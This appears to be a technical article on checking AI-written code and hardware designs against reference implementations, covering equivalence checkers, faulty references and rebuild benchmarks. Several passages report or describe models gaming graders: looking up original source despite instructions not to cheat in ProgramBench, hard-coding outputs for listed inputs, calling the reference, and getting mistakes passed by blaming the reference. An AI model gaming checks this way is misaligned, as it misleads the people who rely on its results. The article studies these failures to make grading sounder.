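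Yosys first tries to prove each new module equivalent to the original with a combinational check. If the module has memory, Yosys also uses induction with k = 30. A completed induction would normally cover runs of any length, but Ghorab and colleagues describe their proofs as limited to 30 cycles and warn that the proofs may miss faults that appear later. Their check may also accept a module that resets differently from the original if the two soon behave the same way.

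The projects' own testbenches were almost useless for grading, because code that compiled passed them 95–97% of the time. The median testbench exercised about 67% of the design and contained only one check of the results.

The formal scores were much lower. The table shows six of the 11 models tested, all now old. The benchmark divides each design into sections of logic, and the table's last column gives partial credit for the share that match the reference.

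| Model | Compiles | Proved equivalent | Matching sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.2% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 50.6% | 12.5% | 34.8% |

If 96% of the code that compiled also passed simulation, about 72% of Qwen3-Coder's designs that passed simulation failed the formal check. The gap is partly due to weak testbenches, which missed faults that better ones would have caught.

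Formal equivalence checking hardly changed the ranking of the models. Simulation scores are available for only three of the 11 models, but compilation rates are a close substitute because nearly all the code that compiled passed simulation. Ranking all 11 by formal equivalence instead of compilation swaps only two neighboring pairs, DeepSeek-R1 with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with Qwen2.5-14B-1M. The formal scores in the first pair differ by only about two tasks. On this evidence, simulation can be adequate for ranking models of very different ability, but it greatly overstates how many of their designs are correct.

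The formal scores may be too low for other reasons. The model is shown how the rest of the chip uses the missing module, but the check covers every input to that module, so a design could work in the chip and still fail on inputs that the chip never sends. Comparing the complete chips would avoid this, though the check would be larger. The published scores also don't separate designs with a counterexample from those that Yosys merely couldn't prove correct.

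Yosys's limits also affected which tasks the benchmark includes. Ghorab and colleagues kept only tasks for which the standard script could prove the reference equivalent to a copy of itself, which is true of every circuit. Of 3,062 tasks, 1,114 passed. The excluded tasks may include designs that are harder to check, and the scores may not apply to them.

Partial credit helps distinguish a nearly correct design from a completely wrong one. If a reference has three sections and the candidate matches two, the candidate scores 67% instead of 0%. This score is useful for tracking progress, but it is weak evidence that a circuit is usable, because an adder with one wrong output bit could match most of the reference and still give wrong sums.

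### A C program as the reference

A hardware reference doesn't have to be another circuit. Chip makers often write a C or C++ model first, and companies such as Synopsys and Cadence sell tools that compare it with the finished RTL. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, use this approach to guide language models:

1. A compiler's analysis splits the C program into functions and determines which ones depend on others.
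2. Starting with functions that depend on no others, a model writes an RTL module for each function. It also writes a *harness*, which gives both versions the same inputs and requires the same outputs.
3. For a sequential module, the harness specifies how many clock cycles the circuit may take to produce its result.
4. An equivalence checker called hw-cbmc compares the module with its C function. If they differ, the model uses the counterexample to revise the RTL, up to 20 times.

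The harness solves the timing problem, since the C program specifies the result but not the clock cycle in which it should appear. However, the same model writes both the harness and the design. If the model omitted an output from the comparison, a faulty design could pass. A grader should either write the harness or check it separately.

Li and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, now old models, on arithmetic circuits for 16-bit floating-point numbers and HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for AI chips. They ran each of 23 modules 20 times. The table shows some of the results:

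| Module | Correct on first attempt | Correct after revisions |
|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 addition, combinational | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 addition, sequential | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication, combinational | 95% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication, sequential | 60% | 80% |
| 16-bit multiplication | 15% | 95% |

The sequential versions were harder because the model also had to get the timing right. Counterexamples made a large difference. On one module, they raised the success rate after revisions from 55% to 95%.

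Splitting the work also helped. The system never succeeded when it had to write the 16-bit adder as a single task, but it wrote each of the adder's modules correctly in at least 85% of runs. The full adder needs every module to be correct, and two of them succeeded in 85% and 95% of runs, so it would succeed at most about 81% of the time.

The smallest circuits don't require a solver. The combinational HiFloat8 designs have only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a simulator could try them all.

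The checkers that compare C with RTL are complicated programs and can have bugs of their own. *Who checks the checkers?* (Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, 2024) is about finding such bugs automatically.

### Splitting a proof that is too large

Tang and colleagues developed RTLREX, which recovers readable RTL from a netlist, much as a decompiler recovers source code from a compiled program. The netlist is therefore the reference. RTLREX handles only combinational circuits, which avoids questions of timing and state, but arithmetic circuits can still be too large to check directly in one step.

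Multiplication is the main difficulty, as it was for SMT solvers. RTLREX can avoid reasoning about each gate separately by turning groups of gates into algebra. For the half adder above, with bits treated as the numbers 0 and 1,

s = a + b − 2ab and c = ab.

The carry bit is worth 2, so the circuit's result is

s + 2c = a + b − 2ab + 2ab = a + b.

The ab terms cancel, which proves that the gates perform addition. RTLREX applies the same method to much larger circuits by subtracting the recovered formula from the netlist's formula and checking whether all terms cancel. It takes the difference modulo 2^w for a w-bit output, so the proof accounts for wraparound.

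Besides using intermediate circuits, as described earlier, RTLREX can split a proof at a wire inside the circuit. Suppose the circuit calculates a × b and then uses the product in other logic:

1. An algebraic proof shows that a particular wire in the netlist always carries a × b.
2. RTLREX replaces that wire, and the product in the new design, with a fresh input t.
3. A solver proves that the remaining logic in both circuits gives the same outputs for every value of t.

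The solver no longer has to reason about multiplication. The third step can fail for a value of t that a × b never takes, so a failure there doesn't prove that the complete circuits differ.

The test set had 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest. RTLREX recovered readable designs for all of them and proved each one equivalent to its netlist. Two earlier tools reported success on 23 and 26 of them. Fifteen of RTLREX's proofs needed only direct checks, six used algebra, and nine combined several methods. The largest netlist, the sum of 13 products mentioned earlier, had 91,584 gates.

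Failed checks also helped the model find details that were hard to see in the gates. In one circuit, the model's first design gave wrong results for some sums. The model requested tests near the failure and found that a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, while a sum of 512 contributed −512. This showed that the circuit stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number, whose largest value is 511. The corrected design passed the check.

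Tang and colleagues also gave RTLREX 100 tables that listed every input and output of a small circuit. These circuits had at most 16 input bits, so the grader could run every case. RTLREX produced a correct design for all 100. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 81 correct designs without RTLREX's specialized tools. Of its 19 failed runs, 17 produced no design, one produced a design with a counterexample, and one was inconclusive.

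An equivalence check would also accept a design that copied the table. Tang and colleagues therefore also inspected the correct designs and counted only those that expressed the calculation in terms of whole numbers or fields. By this standard, RTLREX recovered 80 of the 100 circuits and the model alone 74. Three of the model's other correct designs used a general formula but overrode its result for a few listed inputs.

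## When the reference is wrong

When a candidate and its reference differ, the candidate is often at fault. The Linux command `chown ann: notes.txt` should make Ann the owner of the file and assign the file to her login group. Lack (2026) reports in *chown from rust-coreutils does not set the default/login group* that a Rust rewrite of `chown` doesn't set the group, although the original's manual documents this behavior.

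In other cases the reference is wrong, as many gold queries were. Dasu and colleagues found an example in Katran, the program that spreads Meta's incoming network traffic across its servers. One line should compare two protocol numbers, but it uses `=` instead of `==`, so it overwrites one with the other. A correct translation has to differ from the original there.

Sometimes both behaviors are defensible. GNU's `env` accepts an environment variable with an empty name, while the Rust rewrite refuses it and prints a warning, according to uutils' *Extensions over GNU* (2025). Few people need such a variable, but a script that sets one works only with GNU's version.

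### Two faulty C programs

Dan Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR program, used two small C programs in a 2026 keynote, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. The first prints a greeting:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);
}
```

Here `argv[1]` is the first word the user types after the program's name. If the user types nothing there, `argv[1]` is a null pointer, and printing it as text is undefined behavior. Wallach describes the result as a crash, though with GNU's C library the program prints "Hello, (null)". C2Rust's translation passes the same pointer to the same function, so it has the same bug. Wallach calls this *bug-for-bug compatible*. His handwritten Rust version greets an empty name instead.

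The second program, slightly adapted, checks a password:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    char typed[8];
    int ok = 0;
    strcpy(typed, argv[1]);
    if (strcmp(typed, "s3cr8tpw") == 0) ok = 1;
    if (ok) printf("Welcome!\n");
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies the typed word without checking that it fits. If the compiler has placed `ok` directly after the array, the ninth letter of a long word overwrites `ok` with a nonzero value, and the program accepts a wrong password. Google's Gemini translated the C program into a Rust program that compares the typed word with the password directly and exits quietly if there is no word. Wallach judged the translation perfect.

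Three possible grading rules disagree about what the Rust version has to do:

| Typed word | Strict equality with the compiled program | Refinement of the C source | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| `guess` | No output | No output | No output |
| `s3cr8tpw` | "Welcome!" | Anything | "Welcome!" |
| `aaaaaaaaa` | "Welcome!" | Anything | No output |
| None | Crash | Anything | Not stated |

Strict equality rejects Gemini's translation because the translation lacks the security hole. Refinement accepts it, but that is weak evidence that the translation is right. As the second row shows, even the correct eight-letter password overflows the array, because C ends a string with a zero byte. In practice the extra byte does no harm, because it writes a zero over a zero. But under C's rules, the program has no defined run that prints "Welcome!". Refinement would therefore also accept a Rust program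 that never lets anyone in, and one that welcomes anyone who types at least eight letters.

Following the intended behavior gives the most sensible answers, but the code doesn't state what was intended. The intent is easy to infer for the password but hard to infer for a missing word. When the word is missing, Wallach's handwritten greeting continues with an empty name, and Gemini's password check exits.

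The simplest solution is to correct the reference before grading. Someone who decides that a missing word should produce no output can replace the body of the program with one line:

```c
if (argc > 1 && strcmp(argv[1], "s3cr8tpw") == 0) printf("Welcome!\n");
```

The corrected reference has a defined result on every input. An ordinary equivalence check against it passes Gemini's translation and fails the two bad programs that the refinement check accepted. Someone decompiling the password program would need to keep the original reference, because the corrected one would hide the vulnerability.

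### Equivalence except for declared faults

Heimdall, a system built by Dasu and colleagues, translates eBPF programs from C to Rust. The Rust version must match the C reference except where the reference has one of two kinds of fault. eBPF programs are small extensions that Linux loads into its kernel to filter network traffic or record what other programs do. Before loading one, the kernel checks that it will finish and stay within its memory, but many ordinary mistakes pass this check.

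A language model writes the translation, and the compiler, the kernel's own check and a set of fixed rules for safe Rust each have to accept it. Heimdall then runs both compiled programs symbolically and asks the solver Z3 whether they can differ. It compares return values, the tables that the programs share with other software, and the sequence of events they send. The condition it proves is

for every input x, if safe(x), then C(x) = Rust(x).

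An input is safe if every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and any memory the program reads before writing to it contains zeros.

The program `bashreadline`, which reports the commands people type, shows why both conditions are useful. In simplified form:

```c
struct { u32 pid; char text[80]; } event;     // not cleared
event.pid = current_process();
read_string(event.text, 80, typed_line);      // result ignored
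send(&event, 84);
```

If someone types `ls`, the string and its end byte fill three bytes of `text`, and the program sends the other 77 bytes still holding whatever was in memory before. Dasu and colleagues found kernel addresses there, which an attacker can use to work out where the kernel sits in memory. Linux randomizes that location to make attacks harder. The Rust translation clears the event first and sends nothing if reading the string fails. A strict check would report both improvements as errors, but neither affects the result on a safe input.

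This rule allows far fewer departures from the reference than refinement does, because the compiled C program has a definite result even where its source is undefined. But the proof doesn't cover what the translation does when a helper fails. The fixed rules require the Rust code to handle the failure but don't specify how, so two translations could handle it differently and both pass.

Heimdall proved 109 of the 115 translations equivalent, and those 109 cost an average of $3.04 each. For three other programs, it proved only some of the functions that the kernel calls, because the proofs of the rest ran out of time or memory. The last three programs were too large for it to prove anything. On 51 of the programs, coding agents produced 36 to 50 equivalent translations with feedback from Heimdall's checks, depending on the model, compared with 6 to 11 when they worked alone. All of these models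 are now old.

The work also exposed bugs in nine C programs, eight from the collection of 115 and one in Katran, which Dasu and colleagues examined separately:

| Fault in the C program | Programs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory not cleared before use | bashreadline, offcputime | Leaves old memory contents in the output |
| Copies too many bytes | filetop, gethostlatency, slabratetop | Exposes memory beyond the end of a string |
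| Copies too few bytes | biostacks, biosnoop | Cuts command names short |
| Uses a return code meant for another kind of program | BMC | Drops network packets that should pass |
| `=` instead of `==` | Katran | Overwrites a stored value |

Developers have fixed all of these except the one in BMC, a project inactive since 2021. The most serious was in `filetop`, which exposed about 4,000 bytes of neighboring kernel memory with each file name.

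Some of these faults affect safe inputs too. In `biostacks`, the programmer used the size of a pointer, which is 8 bytes, instead of the size of the 16-byte array it points to. The Rust interface returns the whole array and doesn't let the caller choose a length, so the translation gives a different result on ordinary runs. Heimdall can prove such a translation equivalent only after someone corrects the C program.

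### Letting a model decide who is at fault

When Z3 finds a difference, Heimdall gives a language model the C program, the Rust program and the counterexample, and the model decides which program is at fault. A wrong decision has different consequences in each direction:

| Model's verdict | What happens next | Result if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The translation is wrong | The model revises it, using the counterexample | The revision may copy the C bug, and the proof then succeeds |
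| The C program is wrong | Translation stops and a developer reviews the report | The developer spends time on a false report |

The first kind of mistake is harder to notice, because it ends in a successful proof and nobody reviews the difference.

Dasu and colleagues tested the whole process on 34 programs, after inserting a bug into 16 of them. Heimdall reported 13 of the bugs and made no false reports on the 18 correct programs. The lack of false reports is encouraging but weak evidence about the model's judgment, because the model can wrongly report a bug in correct C code only if its own translation is faulty, and that may not have happened often.

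Heimdall missed the other three bugs because the Rust versions behaved exactly like the C ones. One C program was meant to send the first 16 bytes of a record but sent all 32, including two kernel addresses. Rust works out the length from the type of the data, so the model had to choose between a 16-byte and a 32-byte type. It chose the 32-byte type, which matched the C program and preserved the leak. The 16-byte type would have produced a counterexample and exposed the bug. Comparing a translation with its reference can reveal a fault in the reference only if the translator doesn't copy it.

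Triage is riskier when the verdict affects a grade. If a grader passed a candidate whenever a model called its difference from the reference a bug fix, the model that wrote the candidate could get any mistake passed by giving a plausible reason. Heimdall avoids this because blaming the C program ends the translation without a pass.

A separate judge removes the conflict of interest, but it still needs evidence of what the program should do. The agents that Ibrahimzada and colleagues built look for this evidence in type annotations and comments. If there is no documentation, they infer the purpose from the code itself and may mistake its faults for intended behavior.

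Fixed rules are better evidence where they exist. Heimdall's rules include conditions that every correct eBPF program must meet, such as initializing each byte it sends and using only the return codes for its own program type. A reference that breaks one of these conditions is wrong regardless of what its author intended. But fixed rules can't settle most questions about what a program is meant to do, such as whether the password checker should exit or print a message when the user types nothing.

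### The case for copying the bugs

Bug-for-bug compatibility avoids these judgments, because every difference counts against the candidate. It also protects people who depend on behavior that nobody promised them. *Hyrum's law*, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior of a program.

Thousands of scripts rely on the details of GNU coreutils, the set of basic Linux commands that includes `ls`, `cp` and `chown`. The uutils project's Rust rewrite treats differences from GNU as bugs and aims to match the printed output and error codes exactly. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, made most of the Rust commands its default in 2025.

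Small differences still caused failures. For the path `/home/user/.`, GNU's `dirname` returns `/home/user`, while the Rust version returned `/home`. Osolkowski (2026) reported in *dirname behavior incompatibility with GNU coreutils* that this broke homeshick, a tool for managing configuration files. *The Derivative Decides*, a Controlplane Labs blog post critical of the switch, adds that an incompatibility in the `-r` option of `date` broke Ubuntu's security updates.

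Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that an outside audit found 113 issues in the Rust commands. Ubuntu's April 2026 release kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because the Rust versions had timing flaws. Ubuntu 26.10 switched to the Rust versions of these three commands after the project fixed the flaws, according to Holwerda's *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (2026).

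In some areas, the behavior of existing software is the only specification. The web browser Ladybird needed an undo command for text editing, but no standard specifies how many keystrokes a single undo should remove. So its developers ran a large editing test in other browsers, recorded the resulting text and cursor positions, and used those as the expected results (Ladybird, 2026).

Ladybird also followed the exact rule when it moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part turns a web page's JavaScript into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the engine to run. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes directing the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts and requiring the Rust version to produce the same bytecode as the C++ version, byte for byte. The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of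 the several months he would have needed by hand.

None of the 65,359 tests Kling ran gave a worse result. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, while the browser compared their output for every script it loaded.

Requiring identical bytecode was much stricter than users needed, since different bytecode can produce the same web page. But comparing bytes is simple and leaves nothing to interpret. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Ladybird adopts Rust* argues that rewrites often fail because people try to improve the program while rewriting it. When something then behaves differently, they can't tell whether the cause is the old code, the new code or a deliberate change.

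The new program reproduces the old one's faults and some of its structure. Kling's Rust code copies the way the C++ version assigned registers, which makes it longer and less natural than it could be. He ranked compatibility first and correctness a close second.

Ladybird accepted this drawback only briefly. In its March update, a month after announcing the port, Ladybird (2026) reported deleting the C++ version and starting to remove code that existed only for compatibility. From then on, the developers could correct inherited mistakes as separate changes and check them against the written JavaScript standard. The exact rule suits a rewrite whose owners plan to correct inherited mistakes later. It is a poor choice for the password checker, because anyone who used the faithful translation before the correction would have a security hole.

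### Recording the exceptions

A grader can keep most of the benefits of the exact rule by listing the inputs on which the candidate should differ from the reference. If E(i) is true for the inputs on that list, the corrected reference is

reference′(i) = fix(i) if E(i) is true, and reference(i) otherwise.

The candidate then has to match reference′ everywhere. For the password checker, with the compiled program as the reference, two exceptions are enough:

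| Input | Compiled C program | Required instead | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than eight letters | May print "Welcome!" | No output | The overflow defeats the password |
| No word | Crashes | Exit without output | The owner's decision |

An exception should specify the required result, not just excuse the candidate from matching the reference. If the first row only excluded long words from the comparison, a translation that welcomed everyone who typed nine letters would still pass. Heimdall's two conditions have this weakness because they exclude inputs without specifying what should happen on them. For `bashreadline`, a stricter rule would require the program to send no event when it can't read the string.

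The uutils project runs GNU's own tests on its Rust commands, and version 0.13 passed 96% of them (Linuxiac, *Rust Coreutils 0.13 Reaches 96% GNU Compatibility*, 2026). But uutils edits some of the tests first, so the 96% measures agreement with GNU after those edits. For example, one uutils script changes an expected error message, with a comment that the project's own messages are better.

For some errors in `env`, uutils changes GNU's test to expect its own message, which also gives the position of the mistake. The test still checks the exact text and the error code. A patch published by Debian makes a much broader change, deleting all error output before comparing how the commands respond to an invalid option. The stated reason is that the Rust output is "better and more consistent". That may be true, but the patched test would also accept a misleading message or none at all.

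Anyone who disagrees with either change can see what the project changed and why. Exceptions to the reference should be as easy to inspect when grading AI-written code. The model that writes the candidate can propose an exception, with a counterexample and a reason, but a person who knows how people use the program should approve it. That person may find that a customer's scripts rely on an apparent bug.

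Until someone reviews a difference, the grader should treat the candidate as undecided and give it no credit. If the reviewer approves the exception, the grader should correct the reference and run every candidate again, because some earlier candidates may have lost credit for fixing the bug in the reference and others may have passed by reproducing it.

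## What agreement with a reference leaves ungraded

Every program agrees with itself, so a copy of the reference passes any equivalence check. So does a candidate that simply calls the reference:

```python
def fast_sort(items):
    return slow_sort(items)
```

This function returns the right list for every input but is no faster than the slow sort. To rule out such candidates, a grader has to require a property the reference lacks or deny the candidate access to the reference.

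### What rules out a copy

| Task | Why a copy fails |
|---|---|
| Optimization | The candidate has to be faster |
| Refactoring | The candidate has to be better organized |
| C-to-Rust translation | The candidate has to be in Rust |
| Decompilation | The candidate has to be readable source code |
| Recovering RTL from a netlist | The candidate has to express the calculation, not list gates |
| Text-to-SQL | The model doesn't see the gold query |
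| Rebuilding a program from its behavior | The model can run the original but can't read it |

The extra requirement has to be specific. A Rust program can call a compiled C function from a short `unsafe` block, so it meets the requirement to be in Rust while keeping all the C function's memory errors. Limiting unsafe code prevents this. Similarly, a decompiler could produce a C file that contains the original machine code as a list of bytes. The file would recompile to an exact match, but an analyst would learn nothing from it.

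### Keeping the reference out of reach

When the candidate only has to do the same job as the reference, the grade depends on how well the tests are designed. Scoring should run on a separate system without the reference, so that any call to it fails. Some tests should also stay hidden, because a candidate could store the answers to the visible ones in a table. If a third of the tests are hidden, such a table could still pass the other two thirds, so a high overall pass rate is weak evidence unless the grader reports results on the hidden tests separately.

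Tests can also be too weak to catch wrong code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ran the *ProgramBench* tests on a trivially wrong program and discarded every test it passed. Before that step, the program passed an average of 18.5% of the tests that a model had written without quality checks, and 3.7% of those written with quality checks.

The AI writing the candidate may also find the original source code online. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of nine model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the models and 1% for the fourth. In most of the flagged runs, the model had looked up the source. For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so blocking internet access is more reliable than detecting cheating afterward.

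Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. Yang and colleagues tested for copying from memory by requiring models to use a different programming language from the original's. Scores fell for two Claude models, rose for three GPT models and hardly changed for the other four. The results don't suggest that such copying explains most of the scores, but a model could still remember a program's design and reuse it in another language.

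A written description can also pass the reference's code to the candidate. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026), a model describes a codebase in structured English and then rebuilds the code from that description alone. The score is

fidelity = (tests that both versions pass) / (tests that the original passes).

If the original passes 90 of 100 tests and the rebuilt version passes 81 of those 90, fidelity is 90%. But a description that restated every line of code could score 100% without making the program easier to understand. The system also revises the description and the code until the tests pass, so a high score doesn't show how the code behaves on other inputs.

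### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

In two 2026 benchmarks, models must rebuild whole programs that they can run but whose source code they can't see. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation group METR, uses 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools. ProgramBench has 200, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. In both, the model gets the program's documentation and has no internet access.

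| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior compared | Exact text output and error messages | Text output, exit codes and files |
| Tests the model never sees | 34% on average | All |
| Requirement for a solved task | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Best model at launch | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 |
| Its share of tasks solved | 56% | 0% |

The 56% comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, reported soon after its release that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task, writing the program in C at one effort setting and in Python at another. These models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

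The programs differ, but part of the gap probably comes from feedback and effort. Epoch AI lets the model run its code against the visible tests without limit. ProgramBench provides no tests, so the model must choose which inputs to try and when to stop. It ended 98.1% of runs itself, usually long before the six-hour limit. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task. The largest MirrorCode tasks can cost far more, with one run costing $2,600 and taking 19 days.

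The strict pass mark also matters, because a program counts as solved only if it passes every test. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Gotree therefore doesn't count as solved, although someone who never edits dates could use the rebuilt version. According to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had a perfect run and four more scored over 99%.

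A perfect score can hide larger gaps, because a candidate can leave out any feature the tests never use. Yang and colleagues found that ProgramBench's tests run an average of 80% of the original program's lines across 100 programs, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. Coverage was only 47% for FFmpeg and 13% for the documentation generator Doxygen. A test can also run a line without detecting a mistake in it. A language model wrote most of the tests, and it may have overlooked the same unusual cases as the models being graded.

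### Qualities the comparison does not observe

Even complete agreement on output doesn't show how a program produces it. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use, and Yang and colleagues note that a matching program could be "orders of magnitude slower" than the original.

A C compiler written by Claude shows how large the difference can be. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 Opus 4.6 agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of GCC's torture tests, a collection of difficult C programs.

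GCC also helped the agents find faults. When Linux didn't work, a test program compiled most of its files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If that version worked, the fault lay outside the selection. If it failed, the program moved some of the selected files back to GCC and tried again to narrow the search. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled two particular files, so the agents also had to test pairs.

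The finished system still uses the reference compiler, GCC, for one part of Linux. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts with 16-bit code that has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's output for this code was more than 60 kilobytes, so the system uses GCC to compile it instead. A test that checked only whether Linux starts would pass without showing that GCC had compiled this code.

harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) used the new compiler and GCC to build SQLite, then ran the same 42 database operations on both versions. The query results were the same:

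| Measurement | GCC without optimization | Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 10.3 seconds | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Inserting 100,000 rows | 0.065 seconds | 0.113 seconds |
| Slowest query | 0.047 seconds | 7,432 seconds |
| Size of the SQLite program | 1.55 MB | 4.27 MB |
| Peak memory while running | 7.4 MB | 9.6 MB |

The new version was 737 times slower overall, but one query accounts for about 98% of its running time. Without that query, it would be roughly 12 times slower.

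harshanu.space blames the slow query on inefficient use of the processor's registers, repeated over about a billion steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because no ordinary processor could complete a billion steps in the 0.047 seconds that GCC's version took. The GCC version must have done far less work, perhaps by looking up values in an index instead of scanning a table. This suggests that the new compiler may have changed a decision inside SQLite without changing the query's result. If so, the running time revealed a fault that comparing the output missed.

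Security can also get worse while behavior stays the same. These two C functions check an eight-letter password:

```c
// reference
int diff = 0;
for (int k = 0; k < 8; k++)
    diff |= typed[k] ^ secret[k];
return diff == 0;

// candidate
for (int k = 0; k < 8; k++)
    if (typed[k] != secret[k]) return 0;
return 1;
```

Both return 1 for the right password and 0 for any other eight letters, so an equivalence check accepts the candidate. But the candidate stops at the first wrong letter, so it takes slightly longer the more leading letters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one letter at a time. With 26 possible letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, each repeated to average out noise, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. A grader that rewards speed would score the candidate higher, because it rejects most wrong passwords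 sooner.

A checker can detect this by running two copies of the candidate on the same typed word but with different secret passwords, and requiring both to take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. The product programs described earlier can prove that this holds for all passwords. The check should cover the machine code, because a compiler could turn the safe version into the unsafe one.

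Other qualities need their own measurements:

| Quality | What a grader can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Running time on typical and large inputs | Rare inputs that are very slow |
| Memory use | Peak memory during the tests | Growth that appears after days of use |
| Readability | Ratings from people who read the code | Problems in parts they didn't read |
| Ease of maintenance | How often a requested change breaks something | Problems with other kinds of change |

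Yang and colleagues compared the structure of rebuilt programs with that of the originals, using only rebuilt versions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. For four models examined more closely, the rebuilt programs had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and those functions were longer on average. These differences may make the code harder to maintain, but line counts are weak evidence of that, because some of the missing lines may belong to features the rebuilt program lacks, and a shorter program can be easier to understand.

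Carlini calls the quality of the C compiler's Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, also reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Late in the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. These failures are more direct evidence of a maintenance problem than the length of a function, though the limits of the model making the changes may be part of the cause.

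### A reference beside a written specification

A grader can also check a candidate against both a reference and a written specification. *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 178 tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model receives an English description and writes a formal specification and a program. The specification has a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct results. Dafny then tries to prove that the program meets the specification. If the proof fails, the model gets up to five rounds to repair the program, its loop invariants or the specification.

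Liu and colleagues then compare each verified program with a reference that has its own specification. To count as equivalent, the program must accept the same input types and return the same result type as the reference. Dafny must also prove that their preconditions are equivalent, that their postconditions are equivalent, and that both programs return the same result on every valid input.

| Model | Verified | Also equivalent to the reference | Difference |
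|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3% | 77.5% | 12 programs |
| Opus 4.7 | 89.9% | 84.3% | 10 programs |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.6% | 86.5% | 9 programs |

Some of these 12 verified programs from Sonnet 4.5 may be wrong, because the model wrote the specification they had to meet. If that specification is too weak, a wrong program can pass. For example, if a sort only has to return numbers in order, a program that returns a list of zeros passes. Comparing the program's output with the reference's would expose such a mistake.

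A correct program can also fail the comparison. One SkillForge task asks for a program that multiplies a nonnegative number by 10, and the reference accepts only nonnegative numbers. A program that multiplies any integer by 10 gives the same result on every input the reference accepts, but its precondition is different, so it doesn't count as equivalent. Two programs can also return the same results while one has a less detailed postcondition.

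Other programs may be equivalent even though Dafny can't prove it. Liu and colleagues limit each verification attempt to 30 seconds, and the example they print gives Dafny no hints for the equivalence proof. Dafny can prove equivalence under these conditions for multiplication by 10, but proving that a loop and a recursive function are equivalent often requires an induction argument. The published results don't separate programs with a counterexample from those without a proof, so the 12 programs could include any mixture of wrong, acceptable and undecided ones.

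The reference or its specification may also be wrong. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier analysis found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny collection, and that its own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. SkillForge took 86 of its 178 tasks from DafnyBench, which drew partly on that collection, so SkillForge's references may include some of the same errors.

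The share of correct programs could be below 77.5%, because a program can match a faulty reference. It could also be above 84.3%, because some programs that Dafny couldn't verify may be correct. The most useful result is the list of 12 programs on which the two checks disagree, since a reviewer can find out whether the specification, the program, the reference or the proof attempt is responsible.

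Checking a program against a formal specification and comparing it with a reference implementation are most useful together when different people or systems produce the specification and the reference. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found that some formal specifications repeat an implementation. Checking a program against such a specification adds little to comparing it with that implementation, because the specification contains the same mistakes. The study also found that a handful of specifications allowed trivial solutions, which comparison with a separate reference could rule out.

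Zeng and colleagues also describe a way to detect a weak specification without a reference. Suppose a function should return the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. Dafny takes an arbitrary number that meets this condition and tries to prove that it equals the function's result. For a = 1 and b = 2, the number 5 meets the condition, but the function returns 2, so the proof fails. This test is too strict when a task has several correct answers, such as sorting customers by surname when those with the same surname can appear in any order. It also can't detect when the program and specification both describe the same wrong task, which a correct reference would reveal.
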